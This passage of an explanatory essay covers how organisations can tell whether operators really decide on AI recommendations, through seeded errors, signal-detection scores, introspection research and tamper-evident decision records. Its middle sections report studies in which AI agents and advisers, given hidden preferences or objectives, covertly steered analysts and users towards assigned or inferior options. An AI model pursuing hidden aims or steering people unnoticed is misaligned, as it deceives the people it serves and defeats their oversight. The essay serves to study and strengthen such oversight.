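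That comparison is close to a definition quoted in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), under which reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A doctor who gives good advice a weight of 0.9 and bad advice a weight of 0.2 is clearly using other evidence. If she gives both a weight of 0.75, she may be reading the file carefully, but her reading isn't helping her decide when to follow the advice.

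That comparison requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. In ordinary work, this may not become clear for months, if ever.

### Seeded errors

An organisation can avoid the wait by inserting wrong recommendations itself and seeing whether the operator rejects them. Airports have long used a version of this called threat image projection. The system adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener reports a suspected threat, she learns at once whether the system added it. If it did, she checks the X-ray again without the added item; otherwise, staff search the bag.

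The tests also counteract people's known tendency to miss things more often when they are rare. Most screeners will never see a real bomb in a bag, but they regularly see projected images of bombs.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. A screener whose detection rate on projected images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of finding the real item. Screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected ones. Detection rates on projected images therefore help identify the better screeners but overstate how many real threats they will find.

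The X-ray machines at that airport had no automatic explosive detection, so screeners judged bags without a computer's assessment. The study therefore supports seeded tests as a measure of vigilance, but it doesn't show that they measure an operator's willingness to contradict a machine, which is where the doctors in the heart-sound trial failed.

Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies plant flawed proposals from AI agents among those that staff must authorise, and report the share that staff override. They cite clinical laboratories, which US regulators require to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patient samples. Researchers have planted failures to test the AI monitors that watch other agents, but Pistillo and colleagues say nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

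### Two operators and 200 cases

Suppose two operators each review 200 recommendations, of which 20 are seeded errors and 180 are sound.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors rejected | 14 of 20 (70%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 8 of 180 (4.4%) | 8 of 180 (4.4%) |
| Agreement rate | 89% | 95.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.2 | 0.1 |

B's nine rejections show that she sometimes overrides the system, but she rejects wrong recommendations hardly more often than sound ones. The agreement rates are only 6.5 points apart, and a manager who takes agreement as a sign of quality would still prefer B.

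The last row comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily she says "yes". Let H be the share of errors she rejects and F the share of sound recommendations she rejects. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For A this is 0.52 − (−1.70), or about 2.2. For B it is −1.64 − (−1.70), or about 0.06. Zero means that she can't tell them apart at all.

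A test must score how operators handle sound recommendations as well as errors. An operator who rejected 70% of both would catch 14 of the 20 seeded errors, as many as A, but she would also reject 126 sound recommendations, and her d′ would be zero. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that a test that scores only the errors caught rewards suspicion. They are developing a test of how well people work with AI that includes true but surprising statements alongside the planted errors.

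The criterion is a separate quantity that measures how readily she rejects recommendations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that check other models' work, describes it as "where the overseer draws the line" between flawed and sound work. A warning about automation bias may shift the criterion without improving d′. Seeding errors can have the same effect. If 2% of real recommendations are wrong and a hospital seeds errors until 10% are wrong, doctors may reasonably become more suspicious, and will then reject more sound recommendations too.

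The example assumes that all 180 unseeded recommendations are correct. In practice a few will be wrong, and an operator who catches one will seem to have raised a false alarm until someone establishes the right answer.

### How many tests are enough?

Twenty tests give only a rough measurement. The 95% confidence interval around A's 14 out of 20 is about 48% to 85%. B's is about 1% to 24%, so the tests can distinguish A from B, but not from a colleague who catches half the errors. A supervisor would need about 80 tests to know A's detection rate to within ten percentage points, and about 320 to know it to within five.

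The airport data point to similar numbers. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than chance. When the images were hard enough, about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for comparing groups. Before imposing consequences such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average. A reliability of 0.9 took 481.

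A busy screener can meet the lower figures within six months, but many other operators can't. The airport projected threats into 2.9% of images. At that rate, a doctor who reviews 30 recommendations a day would need 92 working days to complete 80 tests, and the hospital may have updated the software by then.

### When planting an error is dangerous

Airport tests are fairly safe because the system removes the fictional item as soon as the screener responds. In a live military system, software would have to cancel a seeded target after an officer approved it and before anyone fired. It can do that, but a single failure could kill people. In a hospital, a false recommendation about a real patient could delay treatment or keep influencing the doctor after it was corrected.

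The safer options are less realistic. A hospital could add a former patient's scan to the queue with a wrong recommendation attached, and block the resulting report from reaching anyone. The doctor would still lose time that a current patient might need. A military could run exercises with old imagery, including a building whose listing is out of date. Researchers can also plant errors in a simulated session, as Dratsch and colleagues did in the mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. But participants in a simulation know they are not treating anyone, and probably behave differently.

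Planting the error can be difficult. When Peh and colleagues instructed a current AI model to state a falsehood about a candidate's documents, it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the test. They now have the model write an honest draft, then insert the error with ordinary code.

### Spotting the test

Operators who can recognise that an error was seeded will catch it without assessing anything. Airport screeners say this sometimes happens because a projected item looks artificial, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 images from a working airport. About one image in six had such a flaw, but the effect on scores was small. They estimate that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8%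 instead of 11.7% without misaligned items.

Repeated images may be a bigger problem. Detection rates rose over the four years at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied. Screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognize the images, and the two effects can't be separated in the data. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, so some could have stayed in use for a long time.

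Projected images can also give false reassurance. A screener who sees threats only in tests may assume that a bag is safe once the system shows that a suspicious item is not a projected image. This is one reason Buser and colleagues want airports to keep running covert tests with real objects.

### Gaming the measures

Any of these signals becomes less informative once operators know that their supervisors act on it. A minimum viewing time is the simplest example. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice about market listings, participants had to keep each listing on the screen for at least 20 seconds. The minimum may have encouraged some of them to read the listing, but it also makes someone who would have clicked after two seconds look the same in the log as someone who needed all 20.

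Operators can also open files without reading them and move the mouse to look active. If the software labels most cases "normal", an operator can enter "normal" as her first judgement every time and appear to agree with it independently. Rewarding speed is worse, because someone who forwards the AI's output unread will always be fastest, so Peh and colleagues record time but leave it out of the score.

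A test with seeded errors is harder to game if the score also counts how the operator handles sound recommendations, since the most obvious way to do well is to tell the errors from the sound recommendations. But an operator could also get an excellent d′ by pasting her cases into a second AI and ratifying whatever it says. When Peh and colleagues gave their AI model a draft with planted errors together with the source document, it corrected every error in all 15 runs.

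All this is more likely when scores have consequences. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on projected images, which gives screeners a reason to look for flaws in the pictures. An organisation will probably get more reliable data if a bad score leads to extra help or a lighter workload, although it then has less power over an operator who doesn't try.

### Checks that take seconds

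Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which can stop a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which uses data from many cases to redesign the system or the work. An operator's d′ takes dozens of tests to estimate, so it belongs to systemic oversight. A supervisor's software or the operator herself could use the following checks on a single approval before the recommendation takes effect.

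| Check | What a bad result means | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Was there time to open and read the evidence? | She ratified | Strong where the minimum time is known; a long time proves little |
| Did she open any evidence that the AI didn't produce? | She ratified, if she couldn't have seen it otherwise | Strong when the answer is no, weak when it is yes |
| Did she drop her first judgement without looking at anything new? | The recommendation changed her mind, perhaps rightly | Moderate; experiments show the pattern but can't say whether a particular switch was wise |
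| Do her mouse and keyboard traces suggest that she missed something? | The case deserves a second look | Limited to a laboratory study of writing, with 81% balanced accuracy |
| Did she just approve a seeded error? | She failed to catch this one | Good for airport screeners over about 100 tests, weak for one |
| Can she say what would have made her reject the recommendation? | She may be ratifying | Follows from the definition of deciding, not from an experiment |

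A single seeded error is more informative when the operator catches it than when the operator misses it. Suppose a supervisor thinks a new operator is equally likely to resemble A or B. If the operator rejects the first seeded error, the chance that she resembles A rises to 93%. If the operator approves it, the chance that she resembles B rises only to 76%, because even A misses three in ten.

The last check is free and needs no software. Before approving the haemorrhage finding, a radiologist can ask herself what a false alarm would look like on this scan and whether she has looked for it. If she can't answer, she still has time to go back to the image. If a hospital required radiologists to type their answers, many of the answers would soon be identical.

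## Why operators' own accounts are weak evidence

After a harmful decision, an investigator will usually ask the operator why she approved it. If nobody recorded her first judgement or tested her with seeded errors, her answer may be the only direct evidence of her reasoning. She may lie to protect herself. Even an honest operator often can't tell how much a recommendation influenced her, so her sincerity is only weak evidence that her account is accurate.

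### Fifty analysts and a coin

Anthropic tested this in 2026 with its own coding agent, Claude Code. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates cause and effect. Each spent about an hour as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend extending it to all farms or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of roughly 3% to 4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report.

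The analysis involved five choices, each with two options that a competent person could defend. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces these choices from Anthropic's account.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
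| Which farms to cover | All members | Only those enrolled in the service |
| How to weight them | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The researchers put this preference in instructions hidden from the analysts. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, the instructions also required the agent to argue honestly, leave the data alone and drop the preference if the data clearly contradicted it. The agent rarely explained why an expert might prefer the other option.

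On the first four choices, the analysts went with the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and many analysts probably hadn't formed one yet. In 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a side nor asked about alternatives.

Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. This estimate probably rests on a few dozen decisions, because analysts seldom took a side before the agent did.

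The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect. It moved the analysts' recommendations by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Each analyst made only one recommendation, so the data fit a true effect of zero as well as one of 30 points. The researchers also tested whether the agent could persuade analysts to make a recommendation that went against their own estimate. That effect was 23 points and was also not significant.

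Four coin flips had already shaped the analysts' estimate by the time they reached the choice that mattered most, which they may seem to have controlled. An estimate well above or below the board's threshold leaves little room for disagreement about what to recommend. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the first four choices alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

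### What the coin reveals

Suppose an analyst measured yield per hectare after the agent argued for it. She might have chosen that measure anyway. Someone reading the transcript couldn't tell, because it would show the agent making its case and the analyst agreeing whether the agent had changed her mind or stated what she already thought. The analyst can hardly tell either, because she heard the agent argue only for yield per hectare and can only guess what she would have done if it had argued for yield per operating cost.

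The coin flips avoid this problem because they make the two groups of analysts alike on average. If the agent had no influence, the same share of each group would choose yield per hectare. Over the first four choices, the gap between the groups averaged 72 percentage points (86% versus 14%).

If nobody picks an option because the agent prefers the other one, then about 72 of every 100 choices would have been different had the coin landed the other way. The other 28 would have stayed the same, and half of those matched the agent's preference by chance. So of the 86 choices that matched the agent's preference, 72 depended on the coin and 14 didn't. No one, including the people who made the choices, can tell which of the 86 depended on the coin.

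This calculation is possible only because the agent's preference varied. Without an assigned preference, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If every analyst had used that version and followed it 86% of the time, their agreement would have looked like expert consensus.

Even the coin can't show whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they went along without being convinced. An analyst who thought hard about the argument for yield per hectare and found it convincing would contribute as much to the 72 points as one who saw two reasonable options and no point in arguing. The switching result makes pure indifference less likely, at least among people who had taken a side, but some of them may have held their view only weakly. A follow-up could give the same people a similar task without the agent some weeks later. Those the agent had persuaded should be more likely to make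 the same choices again.

The trial also does not prove that the analysts ratified. That depends on whether contrary evidence could have changed their choices, and the researchers varied the agent's preference but not the evidence. An analyst whom the agent swayed between two defensible options might still have rejected an indefensible one.

### How the analysts explained themselves

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately. When they justified those decisions, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two percent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to KIberblick, no analyst suspected that someone had assigned the agent's views, and those who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as the rest.

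These figures don't show that 85% of the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence. An analyst who is asked why she measured yield per hectare will naturally talk about farming, as she normally would if a colleague had suggested the measure. Some overlap with the agent's arguments is also inevitable, because there are only so many reasons to prefer one measure to another, though near-identical wording is harder to explain that way. The 52% may even have been right about the last step. Although coin flips helped to produce a gain of 6%, an analyst who compares that gain with a threshold of 4% has reasoned for herself.

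Still, an auditor would find justifications like these in a file, and they would mislead him. He would read a competent argument by an experienced analyst and have no reason to think an AI had settled most of the decision.

The trial has several limits. The researchers told the agent to take a side, which probably made it argue more persistently than an ordinary assistant would. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. Nearly a third of them had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan publicly only after the first 17 participants had started. In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, Lasser (2026) calls the task relatively low-stakes and value-neutral, and expects people to resist more when a question matters to them. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it.

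Following the agent may also have been sensible. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An analyst who has watched the agent write better code than hers has good reason to trust its code, but less reason to trust the choice of outcome measures it offers in the same conversation.

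No analyst made a mistake by following the agent, because both options were defensible. Another experiment, published in PNAS in September 2026, did include wrong answers. Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult an AI adviser about everyday financial or emotional problems (described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful*, 2026). Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, such as a product that locks the buyer into a subscription. These advisers raised the odds of preferring an inferior option roughly five- to eightfold. Yet in the financial scenarios, 86.8% of participants called the basic version of this adviser helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one.

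If half of all advisers were misaligned in this way, a user calling her adviser helpful would raise the chance that it was neutral only from 50% to 53%. If she didn't call it helpful, the chance that it was misaligned would rise to 84%. Complaints are therefore worth following up, but most people the adviser misled won't complain.

### Reasons people give for their choices

Psychologists doubted such accounts long before AI agents existed. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People are sometimes unaware of what influenced them, or aware of it but not of its effect. Anthropic's analysts fit the second description, since they had read the agent's arguments.

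In one of the paper's experiments, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best. The pair on the far right got 40% of the choices and the pair on the far left 12%. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices much as an outsider would, by thinking of a plausible cause, which for stockings would be the quality of the knit rather than their place on the table.

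The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes people supposedly can't report. They also reanalysed a related experiment, which they thought had used the wrong statistical test, and found that its participants did have some access to their reasons. They wanted researchers to ask when people have access rather than whether they do. The stockings experiment is also a harsh test of introspection, because each shopper saw only one arrangement and couldn't observe how a different one would have affected her choice. But this objection gives an investigator little reason to trust an operator's account, because the operator also saw only one recommendation.

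People will even explain choices they didn't make. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photo they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps, and some justified their "choice" with a feature that only the rejected face had. The researchers named this choice blindness. Their 2006 follow-up, *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, compared the wording of the explanations for real and swapped choices and found very few differences.

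The effect occurs with opinions as well as faces. *How to confuse a moral compass* (Corbyn, 2012) reports a survey in which Hall's team asked 160 volunteers how far they agreed with 12 statements, many of them about moral principles. A trick page then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the volunteers' ratings unchanged. When the volunteers reviewed their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of a position they had taken minutes earlier.

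Both experiments have less troubling interpretations. Most people care little which of two strangers is prettier. Some participants may have noticed the swap and been too polite to accuse the experimenter, and others may have answered a slightly different question by describing what they liked about the photo in their hand. Comparing word frequencies may also miss real differences between the explanations. And operators usually know what they approved. But the experiments are still relevant to operators because people can give fluent, specific explanations for a choice using reasons that had nothing to do with it.

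Professionals may be worse than amateurs at reporting what influenced their judgement. In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents and students value a house after touring it and reading an information packet. The listing price differed between packets. According to figures Kahneman later gave, a $100 rise in the listing price raised the agents' valuations by about $41 and the students' by about $48. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, stresses that the students admitted the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and cited the property's features and their own judgement.

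The agents were wrong to say that they hadn't used the listing price, though using it wasn't necessarily foolish, since sellers usually have some idea what a house is worth. The agents may have believed what they said, or they may have known that a professional is supposed to value the house independently and answered accordingly. An operator whose job is to review independently has the same motive to claim independence. In Anthropic's trial, too, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the AI agent's influence.

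Telling people about the influence may not improve their accounts. Requarth describes a 2026 experiment in which people wrote essays on contentious issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes moved towards the suggestions, most didn't notice, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards made a difference.

### A climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its crew had about seven minutes to identify the airliner between its take-off and the missile launch. Several crew members later recalled that it had been descending towards them, as an attacking aircraft might.

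The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the airliner climbing steadily until the crew fired. Some of the crew also remembered a military identification code, but the system recorded the airliner transmitting only the kind that civilian flights use. The Navy's investigators thought that stress was partly to blame, along with "scenario fulfillment," in which crew members who expected an attack unconsciously made the evidence fit one.

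The crew's error was the reverse of automation bias, because the computer's altitude reading was correct and they acted against it. If the investigators had relied only on interviews, they might have concluded that the crew responded reasonably to a diving aircraft, or they might have looked for a fault in the radar.

Despite the recorded altitudes, the crew may have accurately remembered seeing falling numbers that belonged to another aircraft. Some later analysts point out that the system changed the airliner's track number during the encounter and reassigned the old number to a distant US Navy plane, which was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have read the correct altitude of the Navy plane instead of the airliner's.

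### What questioning can still establish

An operator's account is most useful when it covers things she could observe. She can say whether the patient's file opened, whether the phone kept ringing, or whether a manager complained the last time she overrode the system. Little of this appears in a log. The officers who described twenty-second checks of Lavender's recommendations were reporting what they did and did not look at, which took no insight into their own minds. An investigator still has to compare such memories with any recorded data, as the Vincennes case shows.

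Admissions deserve more weight than denials, because an operator gains nothing by saying that she never opened the file, whereas her job requires her to say that she weighed everything carefully.

Written reasons can help if a reviewer compares them with the AI's output. Suppose a doctor approves a recommendation to operate and writes that the patient tolerated a similar anaesthetic in 2019. If the AI never mentioned this, she must have learned it elsewhere, most likely from the file. If every reason in her note also appears in the AI's explanation, the note doesn't show that she looked at anything else. But it doesn't prove that she only ratified the recommendation, because she might have checked each reason against the file and agreed. The comparison also fails if she had a second AI write the note.

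Questions about the rejected option are harder to answer from the AI's text, at least when the AI has argued for only one side. Before he puts his name to an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain how its conclusions would change under alternative choices. A reviewer could ask an operator for the best case against what she approved. A good answer shows that she understands the alternative now, but she may have worked it out only after approving the recommendation.

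K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who defended verbal reports against Nisbett and Wilson's scepticism, argued that people can accurately report thoughts they are having at the moment, but have to infer the answer when someone later asks them why they did something. Researchers therefore ask people to think aloud as they work. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports a study in which 20 professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task down and scrutinised the agent's work, but finished less of the test. Thinking aloud can let an observer hear whether an operator questions a result before accepting it, which the operator may not remember an hour later. But it is impractical for a doctor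 with a full waiting room, and it wouldn't reveal an influence the doctor never notices.

Requiring operators to give reasons may be worthwhile even when the reasons are poor evidence. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick told some participants in a simulated flight task that they would have to justify their performance. Those held accountable for overall performance or accurate decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. An operator may look more carefully at a case if she knows before approving it that she will be questioned and thinks someone will read her answers.

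## What a record must contain to reconstruct the choice

Suppose a health insurer stops paying for a patient's stay in a nursing home, and her family asks why. The insurer searches its system and finds one line: "approved, 14:02:31, user 17".

An investigator learns from that line only that somebody logged in as user 17 clicked a button. He can't tell what the AI recommended, which version of it was running, what else was on the screen or when the screen appeared. He also can't tell whether user 17 opened the patient's file, disagreed at first or had the right to refuse, how many other cases were waiting, or whether the insurer carried out what she approved.

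The operator's memory won't reliably fill gaps in the record, so the system has to collect the information while she works. In a test described in *Brain API* (2026), a reader could answer all six of an auditor's questions from a full decision record, but only two from the ordinary log of a program that admits or rejects requests. The developers designed both the record and the test, so the perfect score means little, but the log's failures are more informative. Two of the four missing answers concerned alternatives, which the program could not log because it received only one proposal at a time. An operator who sees a single recommendation also receives no alternatives to record.

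### The fields

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes testing whether a record needs a particular item by removing it and seeing what a reader can no longer do. The reader should be able to explain the decision, see how far it reaches, repeat it and challenge it. For an approved AI recommendation, the reader should also be able to judge whether the operator was in a position to refuse.

| Field | Question it settles |
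|---|---|
| Model version, settings and instructions | Which system made the recommendation? |
| Inputs | What did the system know about the case? |
| Exact screen shown | What did the operator see, and what would she have had to scroll or click to find? |
| Options left out | What had the system ruled out before she saw anything? |
| First judgement | What would she have chosen without the recommendation? |
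| Evidence opened, including on earlier visits | Could she have come across a reason to refuse? |
| Times of display and action | Did she have time to read it? |
| Edits | Did she change the recommendation before approving it? |
| Reasons for agreeing or overriding | What did she think mattered, before anyone knew the result? |
| Queue length | How much other work was waiting? |
| Authority | Could she refuse, and whose permission did she need? |
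| Action taken | Did the system do what she approved? |
| Later outcome | Was the recommendation right? |

An aircraft accident shows why the record must include the exact screen the operator saw. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board, after ice crystals blocked its speed sensors and the crew lost control. The flight data recorder stored the airspeed displayed on the left side of the cockpit, but the pilot at the controls sat on the right, so investigators could not be sure what he had seen. They recommended that recorders also store the right-hand displays and that a camera film the whole instrument panel. An insurer can record what its operator saw more cheaply by saving the page's layout and data, and how far the operator scrolled.

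An operator's actual authority is hard to record. Software usually stores a permission, such as "may override", which every operator has on paper. A record of what happened the last few times she used that permission would be more informative. If a supervisor reversed or questioned nine of her last ten overrides, an investigator should know that before asking why she approved the next recommendation.

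Many systems require a reason only when the operator overrides the recommendation, so the investigator has no explanation from her for the approvals. She should give a reason for those too, and give it before the action takes effect. Brandes points out that a reader can't tell an accurate account written later from a rationalisation, and proposes an automatic check that by default flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision. Even an hour is too long for an approval that takes effect within seconds. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on draft rules in Colorado, similarly asks for records, made at the time, of what a human decision-maker actually considered.

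Requiring a reason doesn't guarantee a useful one. Brandes examined 25 published statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content or an account. In 18, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model graded the statements before Brandes checked the grades.

A first judgement takes extra time, but existing software collects it. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a tool for evaluating documents in which reviewers must complete their own assessment before the AI's appears. The tool then displays the two assessments side by side and logs the reviewers' comments on the AI's reasoning.

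### Two records behind one line

Either of these invented records could fit the entry "approved, 14:02:31, user 17". In both, the AI recommended that the insurer stop paying because the patient had stayed longer than usual.

| | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Case opened | 13:54:10 | 14:02:24 |
| Earlier visits to the file | None | None |
| First judgement | Keep paying (13:58:30) | Stop paying (14:02:27) |
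| Recommendation appeared | 13:58:31 | 14:02:28 |
| Evidence opened | Physiotherapy note of 3 May, then, after the recommendation appeared, an assessment of 9 May | None of the file's 31 pages |
| Reason given | "Couldn't manage stairs on 3 May but climbed a full flight on 9 May" | "Agree", the default in the menu |
| Cases waiting | 6 | 214 |
| Approved | 14:02:31 | 14:02:31 |
| Outcome | Patient readmitted after a fall | Patient readmitted after a fall |

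In record A, the operator read a note that counted against stopping and took a position against it before she saw the recommendation. She changed her mind after opening a later assessment. The AI's explanation mentioned neither document, so she must have got the details from the file. If the later assessment had found that the patient still couldn't climb stairs, she would probably have rejected the recommendation.

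The operator in record B approved the recommendation seven seconds after opening the case, without opening the file. She could not have checked the file for contrary evidence in that time. Her first judgement matches the recommendation, but she entered it after three seconds, so the match is not evidence that she reached it independently. An investigator should still ask whether she had seen a paper copy or discussed the patient by phone.

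The 214 cases in her queue would take 25 minutes at seven seconds each, but almost 30 hours at the pace of record A. If the insurer expected her to finish them that afternoon, whoever set the workload had in effect decided that she would only ratify the recommendations.

Both patients fell, so a reviewer can't tell from the outcome which operator decided. The reviewer should probably judge the rest of the record before seeing how the case ended, because people who know a decision went badly tend to think its risks were obvious.

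### What a complete record still leaves unknown

Every field describes behaviour, so a reviewer can only infer what the operator thought. The operator in record A might have decided to approve as soon as the recommendation appeared, then opened the assessment to find something to cite, and her record would be identical. The evidence against the operator in record B is much stronger, because she never opened the file.

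According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), an auditor can't determine what the approver understood, even with every record. *Authorization Evidence Chains* (Schrock, 2026), a draft technical specification, would have systems sign the times at which an approval request was issued, viewed and approved, so that an organisation can reject approvals that took less than a minimum time. Schrock concedes that these times come from whoever runs the approval system and don't measure human attention.

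The record could also be false. Brandes built a false record that was specific and complete, and it passed every automatic check. A program that reads only the record can't distinguish a false entry from a true one of the same form. To catch the false entry, an investigator needs outside evidence, such as the cited documents or a second record that the operator's unit doesn't control.

### Clocks, chains and custody

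If the server records when a recommendation appears and the operator's computer records when she clicks, their clocks have to agree. If she takes three seconds but her computer's clock is four seconds ahead of the server's, the recorded time will be seven seconds. Engineers can synchronise the clocks over the network or, for short intervals, measure the elapsed time on her computer alone. They also need to record when the page became visible, since the server may send it long before she switches to that window.

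Append-only storage accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, so a correction has to go in as a new entry. A hash chain makes it possible to detect a change that somebody makes anyway. A hash is a short code computed from data, and a good hash function makes it practically impossible to find different data with the same code. In the system that Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested, each entry's code also depends on the code before it:

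hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ).

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous code, ‖ joins the two, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function.

A toy version can be worked out by hand. Multiply the previous code by three, add the number of seconds the operator spent on the case, and keep the last two digits. Starting from 10, three cases of 40, 3 and 25 seconds give the codes 70, 13 and 64. If a supervisor later changes the 3 seconds to 33, the second code becomes 43 and the third becomes 54, which no longer matches the 64 in the log. (The toy is easy to cheat, since 103 seconds would give the same code as 3. SHA-256 has no such shortcut.)

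Somebody who controls the whole log can still alter an entry and recompute every later code. To make such changes detectable, the latest code should be sent regularly to another party, such as an inspector or a regulator, who doesn't need to see the entries. If the supervisor rewrites the log on Friday, it won't match the code the inspector received on Thursday. Someone outside the operator's unit should also keep the log, because the unit's managers may want it to show a slow, careful review that never happened.

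Checking a chain also can't detect that its newest entries are missing. If the third case disappears from the toy log, the remaining codes of 70 and 13 are still correct. Shaw gives the example of an AI agent that refunds $450 just before its database crashes and loses the last few seconds of data. The refund has been paid, but the record of its authorisation is lost, and the shortened chain still passes every check.

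Shaw's system avoids this by saving the entry before releasing the decision, and returning no answer if it can't save. Across 70 runs with deliberate crashes, network failures and full disks, and nearly 156,000 requests, every answer had a saved entry. When Shaw let the database confirm entries before writing them to disk, seven decisions disappeared in five runs, and every chain still passed verification.

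Because the system saved each decision first, the log included 287 for which the client received no answer and 4,548 that arrived after it had stopped waiting. An entry for an approval therefore doesn't prove that the action took place, and the system needs a separate entry for what it then did. Saving first is slower, but this hardly matters for human approvals. One customer's log on Shaw's laptop could take about 58 decisions a second, which is faster than any operator could approve them.

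### Replaying the case

With a good record, an organisation can show the case again to people who don't know how it ended. Suppose the insurer gives the nursing-home case to 40 other operators. Half see the original recommendation to stop paying, and half see a recommendation to continue. If 17 of the first 20 stop payment and 5 of the second 20 do, changing the recommendation from "continue" to "stop" raised the share who stopped payment by about 60 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 35 to 85). A third group that sees no recommendation would show how people decide unaided.

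This measures the recommendation's influence. To test whether operators are deciding, the insurer has to keep the recommendation to stop but change the evidence, for instance by replacing the 9 May assessment with one in which the patient can't stand. If almost everyone still approves, operators are ratifying this kind of recommendation. But the replay can't show what user 17 would have done. She could take part, but she may remember the case, and she has probably guessed why someone is asking.

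Replaying the AI's side is simple for an old-fashioned scoring formula, which gives the same score whenever it gets the same inputs. Generative models are harder to replay because many pick each word, or part of a word, partly at random. Engineers can make the model always take the most likely option, but the output may still vary. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A server that handles many users' requests together may add numbers in a different order when it is busy. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and every later word then depends on that changed text.

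In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different texts. Software that fixes the order of additions in the model's calculations made all 1,000 identical, but it ran more slowly. Few customers have enough control over the provider's servers to do this. By the time of the investigation, the provider may also have retired the model, and a website that the model consulted may have changed.

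So the organisation has to store the full text that reached the operator, the prompt and any hidden instructions, the documents and search results that the model received, and the model's version and settings. The compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) covers part of this, namely whether logs capture calls to outside AI components and those components' outputs and version identifiers.

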